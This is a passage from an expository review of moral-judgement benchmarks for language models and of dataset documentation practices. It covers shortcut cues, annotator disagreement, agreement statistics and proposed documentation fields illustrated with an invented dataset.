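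As with the filtered SNLI, the drop in score from the ordinary test to the hard test does not measure how much models rely on shortcuts. On commonsense morality, BERT-base fell from 86.5 to 48.7 percent, just below chance. Losing its cues should not push a model below chance, but the filter was built from compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so it worked against models of this family. GPT-3, which is from another family and was not trained on the dataset, fell only from 73.3 to 66.0 percent and had the highest score on the hard commonsense items. It may have been less affected because it had not learned the dataset's cues or because the filter was not aimed at it, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

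Some of the builders' other checks are more informative, because they do not depend on a label. BERT-base gave a 55 percent probability that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The name should make no difference, but changing it to "Ruth" lowered the probability to 46 percent and reversed the verdict. In a similar sentence, changing "advised" to "commanded" raised the probability from 37 to 63 percent. Some rise could be right, because commanding somebody to have an operation is arguably worse than advising it, though Hendrycks and colleagues present this result too as oversensitivity to framing.

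They also collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters were split roughly in half, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish these from clear cases. The three models, trained only on clear cases, scored between 56 and 69 percent, where 50 percent is chance. They had apparently learned little about where people disagree.

To test whether the labels hold across cultures, ten English-speaking workers from India relabelled each short commonsense item in the test set. Their majority matched the dataset's label 93.9 percent of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms caused many of the mismatches. The figure is weak evidence that moral judgements in general are so widely shared, because the items had already been filtered for agreement among Western workers and a majority vote hides how many of the ten disagreed.

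### Two philosophers relabel 300 items

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, read and relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts named after moral theories. They found these problems:

| Problem | Part | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Their label differs from the dataset's | Utilitarianism | 19% |
| The prompt needs more context | Utilitarianism | 17% |
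| The prompt needs more context | Deontology | 8% |
| Knowing what is physically impossible is enough | Deontology | 18% |

These shares are rough because they come from samples of 100. The true share for the 18 percent estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 27 percent.

The last finding is the most serious for anyone using the benchmark as a test of ethics. Suppose someone asks a flatmate to water the plants, and the flatmate replies, "But I watered them tomorrow." The label "unreasonable" is correct. A Kantian and a utilitarian would both reject the excuse, but neither needs a moral view to do so. A model could learn that impossible statements are "unreasonable" and give the right answer without knowing anything about duties. This is a shortcut whichever moral theory is true, because it bypasses what the test is supposed to measure.

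By a rough calculation, a model that recognised impossibilities and guessed everything else would label 59 percent of the deontology prompts correctly (the 18 percent that are impossible, plus half of the rest). If the impossible prompts were spread evenly, it would get all four items in a group right about 12 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for pure guessing. That is far too low to explain ALBERT's 64.1 percent on the ordinary test.

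Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin say that their labels can be considered "more 'expert'" than the crowd's because they trained as academic philosophers and the dataset's creators did not. That training may not help with the utilitarianism labels, which record which of two scenarios a typical person from the US would find more pleasant. Seven ordinary Americans may know more about that than two philosophers. The dataset's rule also allowed a pair to stay in when three of seven workers dissented, so a disagreement rate of 19 percent is within the range expected from careful readers. The audit doesn't report how often the two philosophers agreed with each other, which would help to show how many of the 19 percent are errors and how many are contested items.

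Philosophical training helps in judging whether the prompts test the theories in their titles. Not all utilitarians think pleasure is the only thing worth maximising. Rule utilitarians, like deontologists, tell people to follow rules, though they choose the rules by their consequences, so a prompt that only tests whether a model can recognise a duty does not distinguish between the two. Every major theory covers character, not only virtue ethics. A high score on the "deontology" part therefore shows that a model agrees with crowd workers about excuses and job descriptions, but it is little evidence that the model reasons as a deontologist would.

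The findings about missing context and physical impossibility need no special expertise. Anyone can read the prompts and check.

### Scruples and the best attainable score

Lourie and colleagues instead kept the disagreement in their labels. Each of their 32,766 Reddit anecdotes comes with the number of commenters who gave each verdict, and a model has to predict the share of commenters behind each verdict. Half of the anecdotes have eight verdicts or fewer, so the recorded shares are uncertain, and even a perfect model could not match them exactly.

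To find out how well a perfect model would do, the researchers imagine an oracle that predicts the exact share *p*ᵢⱼ of the whole community that would give verdict *j* on anecdote *i*, without information about which members commented. If *Y*ᵢⱼ of the *N*ᵢ commenters gave verdict *j*, the oracle's score is the cross-entropy between the recorded shares *Y*ᵢⱼ/*N*ᵢ and the predicted shares *p*ᵢⱼ.

Nobody knows the true shares, so the researchers estimate how plausible each possible set of shares is. They first fit a Dirichlet distribution to the whole dataset. Its parameters αⱼ work like invented votes added to every anecdote, and the average estimate of a share becomes

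(*Y*ᵢⱼ + αⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + Σₖ αₖ).

They then average the oracle's score over all the plausible shares. Suppose there are only two verdicts, each α is 1, and eight commenters split six to two. The estimated share is 7/10 instead of 6/8, and the oracle's expected cross-entropy is 0.62, so a model that scored 0.62 on this anecdote would have no room to improve on it.

Lourie and colleagues call the resulting estimate BEST. In simulations resembling their anecdotes, it was within 0.1 percent of the oracle's true cross-entropy, and within 1.1 percent when each item had only three annotators. The simulations assume that commenters judge independently, but Reddit users can read earlier comments before writing their own. If they copy one another, the votes are more one-sided than the community's views, and BEST counts the chance influence of the first few comments as something a model could predict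 from the story.

On the development set, BEST was 0.735, and the best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 1.027. Always predicting the overall shares of the five verdicts (54.4 percent for "the other party is wrong", and so on) would score roughly 1.13, so RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and BEST. It closed two thirds of the gap when measured from a very weak baseline, which assigns equal probabilities to all five verdicts and scores 1.609.

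Lourie and colleagues also tested whether writing style gave away the labels. A classifier that saw only stylistic features, such as punctuation, did no better on the anecdotes than one that ignored the text. This is consistent with their reason for using Reddit, that people describing a real quarrel are not writing to fit a label. It does not rule out cues in the content, such as the topic.

Single words were more useful for predicting labels in the second part of *Scruples*, which has 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the anecdotes' titles. Five workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. For one pair, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Choosing by length did no better than chance. A simple classifier using words and short phrases reached an F1 score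 of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.78 for the best model.

The researchers tested which verbs went with the worse action. Four of the verbs that passed show how little such a test can settle:

| Main verb | Times chosen as worse | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruining | 92 | 110 | 84% |
| visiting | 64 | 86 | 74% |
| lying | 132 | 180 | 73% |
| ordering | 3 | 34 | 9% |

"Lying" and "visiting" predict the label equally well, but most people would accept only "lying" as a reason for it. Since the same action could appear in two pairs, the 86 uses of "visiting" may come from as few as 43 actions, and a small number of unpopular visits could produce the link between the word and the label.

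The votes on these pairs probably understate disagreement, because Lourie and colleagues screened workers with MACE before letting them contribute. MACE estimates an annotator's reliability from how well they agree with others, so someone with unusual but sincere moral views could fail the screening.

### Where people and newer models diverge

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), by Russo and colleagues, repeats the comparison of distributions using more recent language models. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real dilemmas, each with a distribution of human verdicts and the reasons people gave. The models matched people's verdicts closely when people largely agreed, but much less closely as disagreement grew.

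Part of that pattern would appear even if a model shared everyone's values. A model that always gives the majority's verdict disagrees with 5 percent of people when they split 95 to 5, and with 40 percent when they split 60 to 40. The gap in verdicts therefore reflects both overconfidence and moral difference. The paper's comparison of reasons is better evidence of a moral difference, because the models appealed to a narrower range of values than people did.

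### A norm that the model may not read

In *Moral Stories*, the norm at the start of each story determines the label. Emelin and colleagues left out controversial norms, so the norm usually agrees with common opinion, and a model can get the label right without using the norm.

The researchers also made a test set from the stories whose two actions had the most similar wording. A classifier given only the action was 80 percent accurate on it, and one also given the norm, the situation and the character's intention was 90 percent accurate. Accuracy was similar on the test set that avoids telltale words, so the researchers infer that word frequency is one of the main surface cues. The pairs are called "minimal", but their actions still differed about half as much as those in the training set, so they could contain other cues.

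In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, a project for a course on AI alignment, Fitzgerald (2024) edited several hundred of the stories by hand or with ChatGPT. He tested a RoBERTa classifier that took the whole story as input, including the consequences of the action.

| Edit | Should the label change, according to Fitzgerald? | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,000 | 99.6% |
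| Different genders or names | No | 324 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading norm | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that praises or condemns the action | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| A detail that reverses the verdict | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The classifier was almost always right about the original stories, and every label in this group was reversed. The 51.6 percent in the last row is therefore roughly how often its prediction changed with the label, not a sign that it was guessing. When the edit replaced an object, the classifier was right about only 6 of 23 stories and apparently gave the same prediction as before for the rest.

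One likely reason is that the tone of the consequences predicts nearly every label in *Moral Stories*. If an edit changes a detail of the action but leaves a bad outcome in place, a classifier that relies on the outcome will not change its prediction. The same cue could explain the perfect score after changes of gender and name. If a model hardly needs the details about the people involved, any prejudice against them is unlikely to show in its predictions, so this test is weak evidence of how it would label stories about the same people without an outcome.

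Fitzgerald also supplied the new labels himself. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and the norm is not to pressure people to start smoking. He changed the cigarettes to candy ones and the label to "moral". Many parents would object to candy cigarettes for the same reason as real ones.

The edits that praise the action are easier to interpret. In some, a character "behaves morally" by doing something terrible, such as shooting a man over a parking space. Accuracy was 77.1 percent on the edits that stated a false verdict outright. A narrator's approval does not make a shooting acceptable on any serious moral view, so a model that changes its verdict because of that approval is taking a shortcut. Subtler wording lowered accuracy further, to 59.4 percent, but some of it added information. Fitzgerald concedes, for example, that throwing away "clothes that could have gone to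 impoverished children" suggests the character could easily have donated them.

The norm edits are the most revealing because the same result can count as a success or a failure. Fitzgerald wanted the classifier to disregard a misleading norm, and it did so 98 percent of the time. But Emelin and colleagues define the label relative to the norm when the model sees one. Under that standard, reversing the norm should often reverse the label, and a classifier that keeps its original label is not applying the norm. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) took this second view. They adapted *Moral Stories* to norms that depart from the mainstream, tested how far language models could adjust to them, and found that the models had a built-in bias. A benchmark builder has to decide which behaviour is correct before interpreting the 98 percent figure.

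### Delphi and its critics

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements that draws on ETHICS, *Moral Stories* and other collections. Delphi correctly judged 92.8 percent of unseen examples from the bank, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3.

Delphi's best-known answers look like successful contrast tests. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. It also answered that throwing a ball is okay, throwing a metal ball is dangerous, and throwing a meatball is rude. These replies are sensible, but danger and rudeness differ from moral wrongness, and a score that counts them together does not show which the model has learned.

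Delphi's 92.8 percent score measures agreement with labels from the same sources as its training data. Delphi could have learned the writing habits of the Commonsense Norm Bank's workers during training, but GPT-3 could not, so some of the 33-point gap between them may come from familiarity with the bank rather than moral knowledge.

Talat and colleagues objected to the project itself. According to Fitzgerald, they argued that societies form and revise their ethics through debate, so a fixed set of labels cannot represent those ethics, and a model can at best report what one group thought at one time. They also found the form of Delphi's answers deceptive, because "you should do your homework" sounds like an instruction from an authority, while the data can only support "these annotators think doing homework is good".

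Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive model, which predicts people's judgements without settling whether they are right. They place it within the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one starts with people's considered judgements, looks for principles that fit them, and may reject a widespread belief that conflicts with those principles. Delphi supplies only the starting judgements, and the researchers say a full system would also need top-down constraints. They acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

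This reply answers the charge that Delphi's makers confused opinion with truth, but their wording makes the two easy to confuse. They call the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and agreement with it "correct", and the model's output is "It's wrong", with no indication of whose view that is. The distinction between opinion and truth matters for detecting shortcuts, because a prejudice that the crowd workers share counts as a bias only by a standard other than their own judgments, such as the principles of justice in Rawls's method.

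A later system, ClarifyDelphi, generates questions about a situation before producing a judgement, which addresses the missing context that Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin found in ETHICS. For example, someone told only that a person broke into a building could ask whether the building was on fire.

### Inherited flaws

Flaws in these datasets can spread to others because builders reuse the items. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets and traced most of them to ETHICS, *Scruples* or Social-Chem-101. They call this the "vast majority", but their table lists 18 of the 45 as independent. Social-Chem-101, a collection of rules of thumb, also supplied the norms for *Moral Stories*.

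MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, includes items from ETHICS, and so do its translated versions. The translated moral questions still ask about US moral standards in 2020. A model can therefore do well on several benchmarks by using a single cue that they all inherited, and the results will seem to confirm one another. An auditor who wants independent evidence has to check where the items came from.

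Clausen and colleagues also object to calling a match with lay judgements "accuracy", because this treats the workers' opinion as moral truth. They prefer "agreement", which leaves every score the same but raises the question of whom the model agrees with.

### Testing reasons as well as verdicts

Clausen and colleagues recommend testing whether a model is consistent, which avoids relying on contested labels. One such test, an invariance test, checks whether the model's verdict stays the same when a scenario is paraphrased. They cite work by Bonagiri and colleagues suggesting that measuring accuracy can't replace this test. Another test gives the model a moral policy and checks whether its verdicts follow from that policy. For example, a policy of never deceiving a relative implies that Priya acted wrongly when she falsely told her brother that a concert had sold out, and even people who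 reject the policy can agree that it implies this. Rao and colleagues found that models applied policies less consistently when the policies conflicted with Western values.

A model can be consistent without having good reasons. A model that condemned everybody who deceives a relative would pass the second test under this policy without reading the policy. Testing it on the same stories with the opposite policy would reveal that it ignores the policy.

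Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) warn that a model may produce the right verdict by imitating text it has seen, without understanding what makes the verdict right. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues therefore scored several steps of moral judgement separately, including whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case and notices when it needs more information. Language models generally did better than people without training in philosophy on the short, tidy scenarios that most benchmarks use. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people.

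The result suggests that the usual scenarios make the task easier because their writers have already picked out the details they thought important. A two-sentence story contains little else, so a model can treat every detail as relevant and still do well. Short items such as those in ETHICS and the Norm Bank have this weakness, while a long Reddit post avoids it by including incidental details.

Scoring reasons still requires a reference standard, because somebody must decide which features are relevant. Readers who disagree about a verdict may agree on which features are relevant, for example that the name of the sister's dog is not, but they would be less likely to agree on how much each relevant feature counts.

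A model's stated reasons may also differ from the cues that produced its verdict. Researchers can check this by editing the story. If a model cites the chewed sofa and never mentions the poster's age, deleting the sofa should affect its verdict and changing the age should not. If the opposite happens, the explanation misdescribes how the model reached its verdict, whichever verdict on the poster is right.

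## What dataset documentation must record

Auditors depend on the builders' records to learn which posts the agreement filter in ETHICS removed, or whose moral views the screening for *Scruples* kept out. Missing records can mislead people even when nobody disputes the labels. Högberg and colleagues describe open-access MRI data whose builders did not document how they processed the scans. The processing made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47 percent when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

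### What the main formats ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset has more than fifty questions, by the count of *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), from why the dataset was built to who will maintain it. Some concern labels, including whether each item has one, who collected the data and how much they were paid, and whether the builders kept the raw version. But none covers how many people labelled each item, what exactly they had to decide, or how the builders merged their answers.

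Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that language datasets include data statements that describe the variety of language in the data and who produced it. According to Gebru and colleagues, Bender and Friedman also see value in recording the annotators' native language or socioeconomic status. For toxicity data, such a record could show whether any annotators spoke the dialect they were judging.

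Data Cards are shorter summaries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes them as documentation for teams, and Gebru and colleagues call an early one from Google a lightweight datasheet. Busy teams are more likely to complete a short form, but they can easily leave out how they merged labels.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) presents a format for documenting labels from crowd workers. Dataset builders use it to record which aspects of the task are subjective, what instructions the workers received, which perspectives the builders favoured or screened out, whether they analysed disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the published labels. This covers much of what a user needs to know about contested items. However, the format has no question about who labelled which items, so the documentation could fail to reveal a false gap between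 topics that arises when strict annotators choose one topic and lenient annotators another. It also has no question about which cues the builders tested.

All these formats produce prose, which software cannot easily search or compare. *Croissant* (2024) presents a format that stores a dataset's description in a file that search engines and machine-learning tools can read. It builds on Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary for describing web content. MLCommons published version 1.1 in January 2026 as the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026).

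*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) extends Croissant with fields for the number of labels per item, the annotators' demographics and an "annotation analysis", which covers disagreement between groups and how the final labels relate to individual answers. One of its examples is DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. The dataset's builders recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for low-quality work. Software can locate the entry that records this, but it is free text, so no program could use it to check whether the 19 people were careless or sincerely disagreed with the others.

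### How fully builders complete them

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets. Of these pages, 92 percent described the items and 95 percent described earlier uses of the data, but only 39 percent described how the builders sampled, cleaned or labelled the items. Two percent listed uses to avoid, and none listed corrections.

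Rondina and colleagues found information about the people who cleaned and labelled the data only on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, where 11 of 25 pages had some. They attribute this to the site's template. In general, dataset builders often supplied information when a site had a field for it and almost never otherwise. The study, which first appeared in 2023, did not cover papers about the datasets, so some builders may have recorded more elsewhere.

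Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, looked at 602 papers instead. On average, a paper documented 64 percent of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 90 percent of the papers discussed limitations and intended uses, but fewer than 25 percent gave the period of data collection. These figures are approximate, because a language model extracted the information and people checked its work for only 102 papers.

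The people who did check often disagreed about the open-ended fields. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.96 on whether a dataset is continuously updated but only 0.45 on the annotation analysis. That field should explain annotators' disagreements, but because careful readers do not agree on what a correct entry is, a high completion rate would not guarantee useful entries.

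### Conference rules and the EU's AI Act

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already required a Croissant metadata file for papers submitted to its datasets track. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now also cover topics such as limitations, biases and intended uses. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, omitting these topics may be grounds for rejection.

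Under the guidelines, dataset builders should report the labelling scheme, the annotators' instructions and agreement scores "where available". The guidelines have no separate required field for the number of labels per item, the annotators' demographics or the pattern of disagreement. Builders should also state what real-world concept the data should measure, but for a moral dataset they could answer "moral wrongness" without stating whose judgement of wrongness they mean.

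NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing these fields, is more specific in places. It prompts builders to consider whether a homogeneous group did the annotation and to describe any human review of a language model's labels. It also suggests "expert validation of ground-truth annotations" as evidence that a dataset is reliable. This works better for X-rays than for material such as quarrels about a dog, where no single label is correct.

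The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their training data, as Jain and colleagues note. Article 10 also requires these providers to use suitable practices for annotation and labelling, examine possible biases, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A provider could meet the last requirement by naming a reference standard. The article also requires datasets to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors", but it does not explain what an error is when careful people give different labels.

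The high-risk category usually excludes toxicity filters and benchmarks of moral verdicts, but it includes systems that screen job applicants, which may learn from labels as debatable as "good communicator". If two interviewers rate an applicant differently, the provider has to decide whether one of them made an error.

### Questions that assume one correct label

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) points out that when people forget that annotation is interpretive work, they confuse "gold" labels with the real-world things they describe. Standard documentation questions can encourage this confusion, so the table suggests replacements.

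| Usual question | What it assumes | Replacement for contested items |
|---|---|---|
| How many labels are errors? | Someone knows the correct label | How many labels did annotators withdraw after a second look? |
| What is the agreement score? | Disagreement means poor quality | How far do people agree with themselves, within their group and across groups? |
| Did experts validate the gold labels? | Experts' judgement is the standard | Whose judgement should the labels record, and who checked that they do? |

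Agreement scores need the most care. A common one is kappa:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is how often two annotators agree and *E* is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose a panel labels 100 comments, half of them in a dialect that every member dislikes. All the members call the 50 comments in the dialect toxic and the other 50 harmless. Then *A* is 1, *E* is 0.5 and κ is 1, a perfect score for labels that record only the panel's prejudice.

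A low score can come from a real difference of values. Suppose a panel consists of two equally large groups whose members judge 100 stories. Everyone within a group gives the same answer, but the groups give opposite answers on 80 of the stories. Two people from the same group always agree, and two from different groups agree 20 percent of the time, so a random pair from a large panel agrees about 60 percent of the time. If half of all the answers are "at fault", then

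κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Careless annotators would also produce a κ of 0.2 if each independently missed an obvious answer 28 percent of the time. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two panels, but comparing individual labels within and across groups would.

Removing either of the two groups would raise κ to 1. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues warn that projects can achieve high agreement by eliminating annotators who dissent. Some screening may still be justified. In an invented case study, Díaz and colleagues exclude people who fail to recognise several unambiguously toxic tweets, to avoid using labels from members of hateful communities. The documentation should report such an exclusion as a decision about whose judgement counts, not only as quality control.

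Agreement also depends on which items the builders choose. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir and colleagues chose posts that people with different experiences would plausibly read differently. Agreement was 0.11 among annotators who labelled them in the usual way and 0.07 among those who first had a conversation about their own lives. The researchers attribute these near-chance scores to their choice of posts and advise against reading them as measures of reliability.

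An unclear question can lower agreement too. The people who checked fields for Arda and colleagues agreed slightly less than expected by chance on a dataset's "publisher", because some thought it meant the website, some the conference and some the dataset builders' employer. Rewording that question would probably raise agreement without changing anybody's values.

### Fields to add

Högberg and colleagues observe that there is no standard way to document the limits of crowd-sourced labels, and propose adding questions to Datasheets about the choices behind a ground truth. The eight fields in the table draw on such proposals and on detection methods that work without a single correct label. They are not an established standard, and would supplement existing questions on topics such as dates, pay and licences.

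The example is an invented dataset called *Family Favours*. It has 1,000 stories in which somebody refuses to help a relative.

| Field | What to record | Entry for *Family Favours* |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Whose judgement the labels should record | Adults in Britain, with separate results for those under 40 and those aged 60 or over |
| Question and answers | The exact wording and every option | "Who, if anyone, behaved wrongly?" The narrator; the relative; both; neither; I need more information |
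| Annotators and assignment | Who labelled, and who received which items | 25 people from each age group. Software randomly drew five from each group for every story, and nobody could skip one |
| Labels and merging rule | Every annotator's label, and how any single label came about | All 10,000 labels, each with a random annotator number and an age group. A second file, "clear cases", gives only the most common answer |
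| Repeat consistency | How often people change their answer to the same question | Everyone judged 20 stories again after four weeks and changed 11% of their answers on average |
| Items dropped for disagreement | How many, under what rule, and on which topics | "Clear cases" omits the 380 stories on which fewer than eight in ten people agreed, including 200 of the 250 about loans |
| Cues tested | How much each cue moves people's answers, by group | In 100 stories, making the relative ill raised blame for the narrator by 6 points among the younger group and 21 among the older (standard error about 3) |
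| Irrelevant edits | Which changes should make no difference, and who decided | Names of people and pets: at least 23 of 25 annotators in each group agreed. Not the narrator's gender: only 21 younger and 13 older annotators agreed |

The options "neither" and "I need more information" let annotators avoid a forced choice. The rule for dropping items matters because a small change to it can produce a different dataset. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by following its original procedure. Changing how many annotators had to agree produced very different datasets.

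The entries on cues and edits let users compare a model with the annotators. If making the relative ill raises a model's probability of blaming the narrator by 20 points, the model resembles the older group and relies on illness 14 points more than the younger one. If changing a pet's name moves the same probability, both groups would call that a shortcut. Gender is less clear, because only slightly more than half of the older annotators agreed that the narrator's gender should make no difference. A developer who wants the model to ignore gender therefore needs a justification other than annotator agreement, such as a policy against discrimination.

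Documentation can also show a dataset's weaknesses. Fifty people are a small sample of British adults, and nobody aged 40 to 59 took part. A user who needs the views of the whole population can see these limits in the record and collect more labels.

### A misuse that the record would prevent

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on the "clear cases" file. The chatbot gives the most common answer for 95 percent of the stories, and the company plans to advertise that the chatbot agrees with people about family disputes 95 percent of the time.

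The record shows that the test left out 38 percent of the disputes because people disagreed about them. The individual labels show how much this matters. On average, the most common answer received 92 percent of the votes on the clear stories and 52 percent on the others. Even a chatbot that always gave the most common answer would match individual people only

0.62 × 92% + 0.38 × 52% = 77%

of the time across all 1,000 stories. The company could still truthfully say that its chatbot usually gives the most common answer in cases where at least eight in ten people agree.

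The record also includes a warning against using the smaller file to look for shortcuts involving money. Only 50 of the 620 stories in that file are about loans, and these are the ones that divided people least. A shortcut based on the word "loan" might show up only in the full file, where the company would have to compare the chatbot's answers with the label distributions.

### Objections to keeping fuller records

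Publishing each annotator's labels preserves minority views that merging would hide, a point for which Díaz and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Prabhakaran and colleagues on releasing annotator-level labels. But it can also threaten annotators' privacy, because answers about religion or family may be sensitive and demographic details can reveal who gave them. The description of DICES-350 uses two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. That makes 30 combinations for 104 people, an average of about 3.5 people per combination. Adding an attribute with four values would make 120 combinations, more than the number of people.

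In their case study, Díaz and colleagues merge demographic categories until no annotator has a unique profile, then publish every answer with the profile of the annotator who gave it. They keep no record of which person gave which answer. This protects annotators, but it also prevents them from withdrawing their answers. Users of the dataset can't tell which labels came from the same person, so they can't estimate an individual's error rate or check whether a model has merely learned each annotator's habits.

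*Family Favours* instead publishes random annotator numbers with only one demographic detail, which at least 24 other annotators share. Someone who knew a few of an annotator's answers might still find the rest, because people have recognisable labelling habits. For more sensitive topics, builders could publish only how many members of each group gave each answer, and let approved researchers see the individual labels. These counts are enough to compare a model with each group. In either case, annotators should know before they start what the builders will publish.

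Some fields cost much less to complete than others. Projects that collect several labels per item already have the individual labels, and writing down the question or the merging rule takes minutes. The fields that need new answers are the expensive ones. For *Family Favours*, the repeated stories add 1,000 labels to the original 10,000, and each cue tested on 100 edited stories with ten readers each adds another 1,000. Workers in Díaz and colleagues' case study earn $6.25 for labelling 40 tweets, so 1,000 labels at that rate cost about $156. Stories take longer to read than tweets, so labelling them would cost more, but a project could still afford to test the few cues it considers most likely to cause trouble.

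Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that documentation always takes time and may expose an organisation to legal risks. Arda and colleagues report that 16 percent of authors surveyed after the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track had difficulty submitting, mainly because of hosting and Croissant files.

People may also answer a longer form more carelessly. In their review, Munir and colleagues found that organisations often use frameworks such as *CrowdWorkSheets* for show, putting internal convenience ahead of disclosing harm or uncertainty. Language models make this easier, since they can fill in a form from a paper in one pass. Arda and colleagues found them far from reliable on the long-form fields, where the answer has to be pieced together from several parts of the paper. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the questions are supposed to make dataset builders think, and perhaps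 change their plans, before they collect any data.

Documentation forms can discourage generic statements, such as "annotators may have biases", by asking for things that other people can check. If the builders publish each annotator's labels, anyone can recalculate the agreement within each group, merge the labels by a different rule or count the contested items. Other people can't check the choice of which group's judgements serve as the reference standard in this way, but builders can at least publish that choice before labelling begins, so that they can't later pick whichever group best fits the results.

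Finally, demographic fields may suggest that everyone in a group thinks alike. Even people who share an experience may not label differently from others. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir and colleagues recruited some participants for their direct experience of a topic. These participants found the posts more relevant to their identity than other participants did, but did not rate them as significantly more harmful.

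Reporting the disagreement within each group would help to correct the impression that members of a group mostly agree. If 60 percent of the older annotators and 50 percent of the younger ones blame the narrator of a story, two people from different groups will disagree 50 percent of the time, and two older people will disagree 48 percent of the time. Knowing that two annotators are both older therefore does little to help predict whether they will give the same answer.
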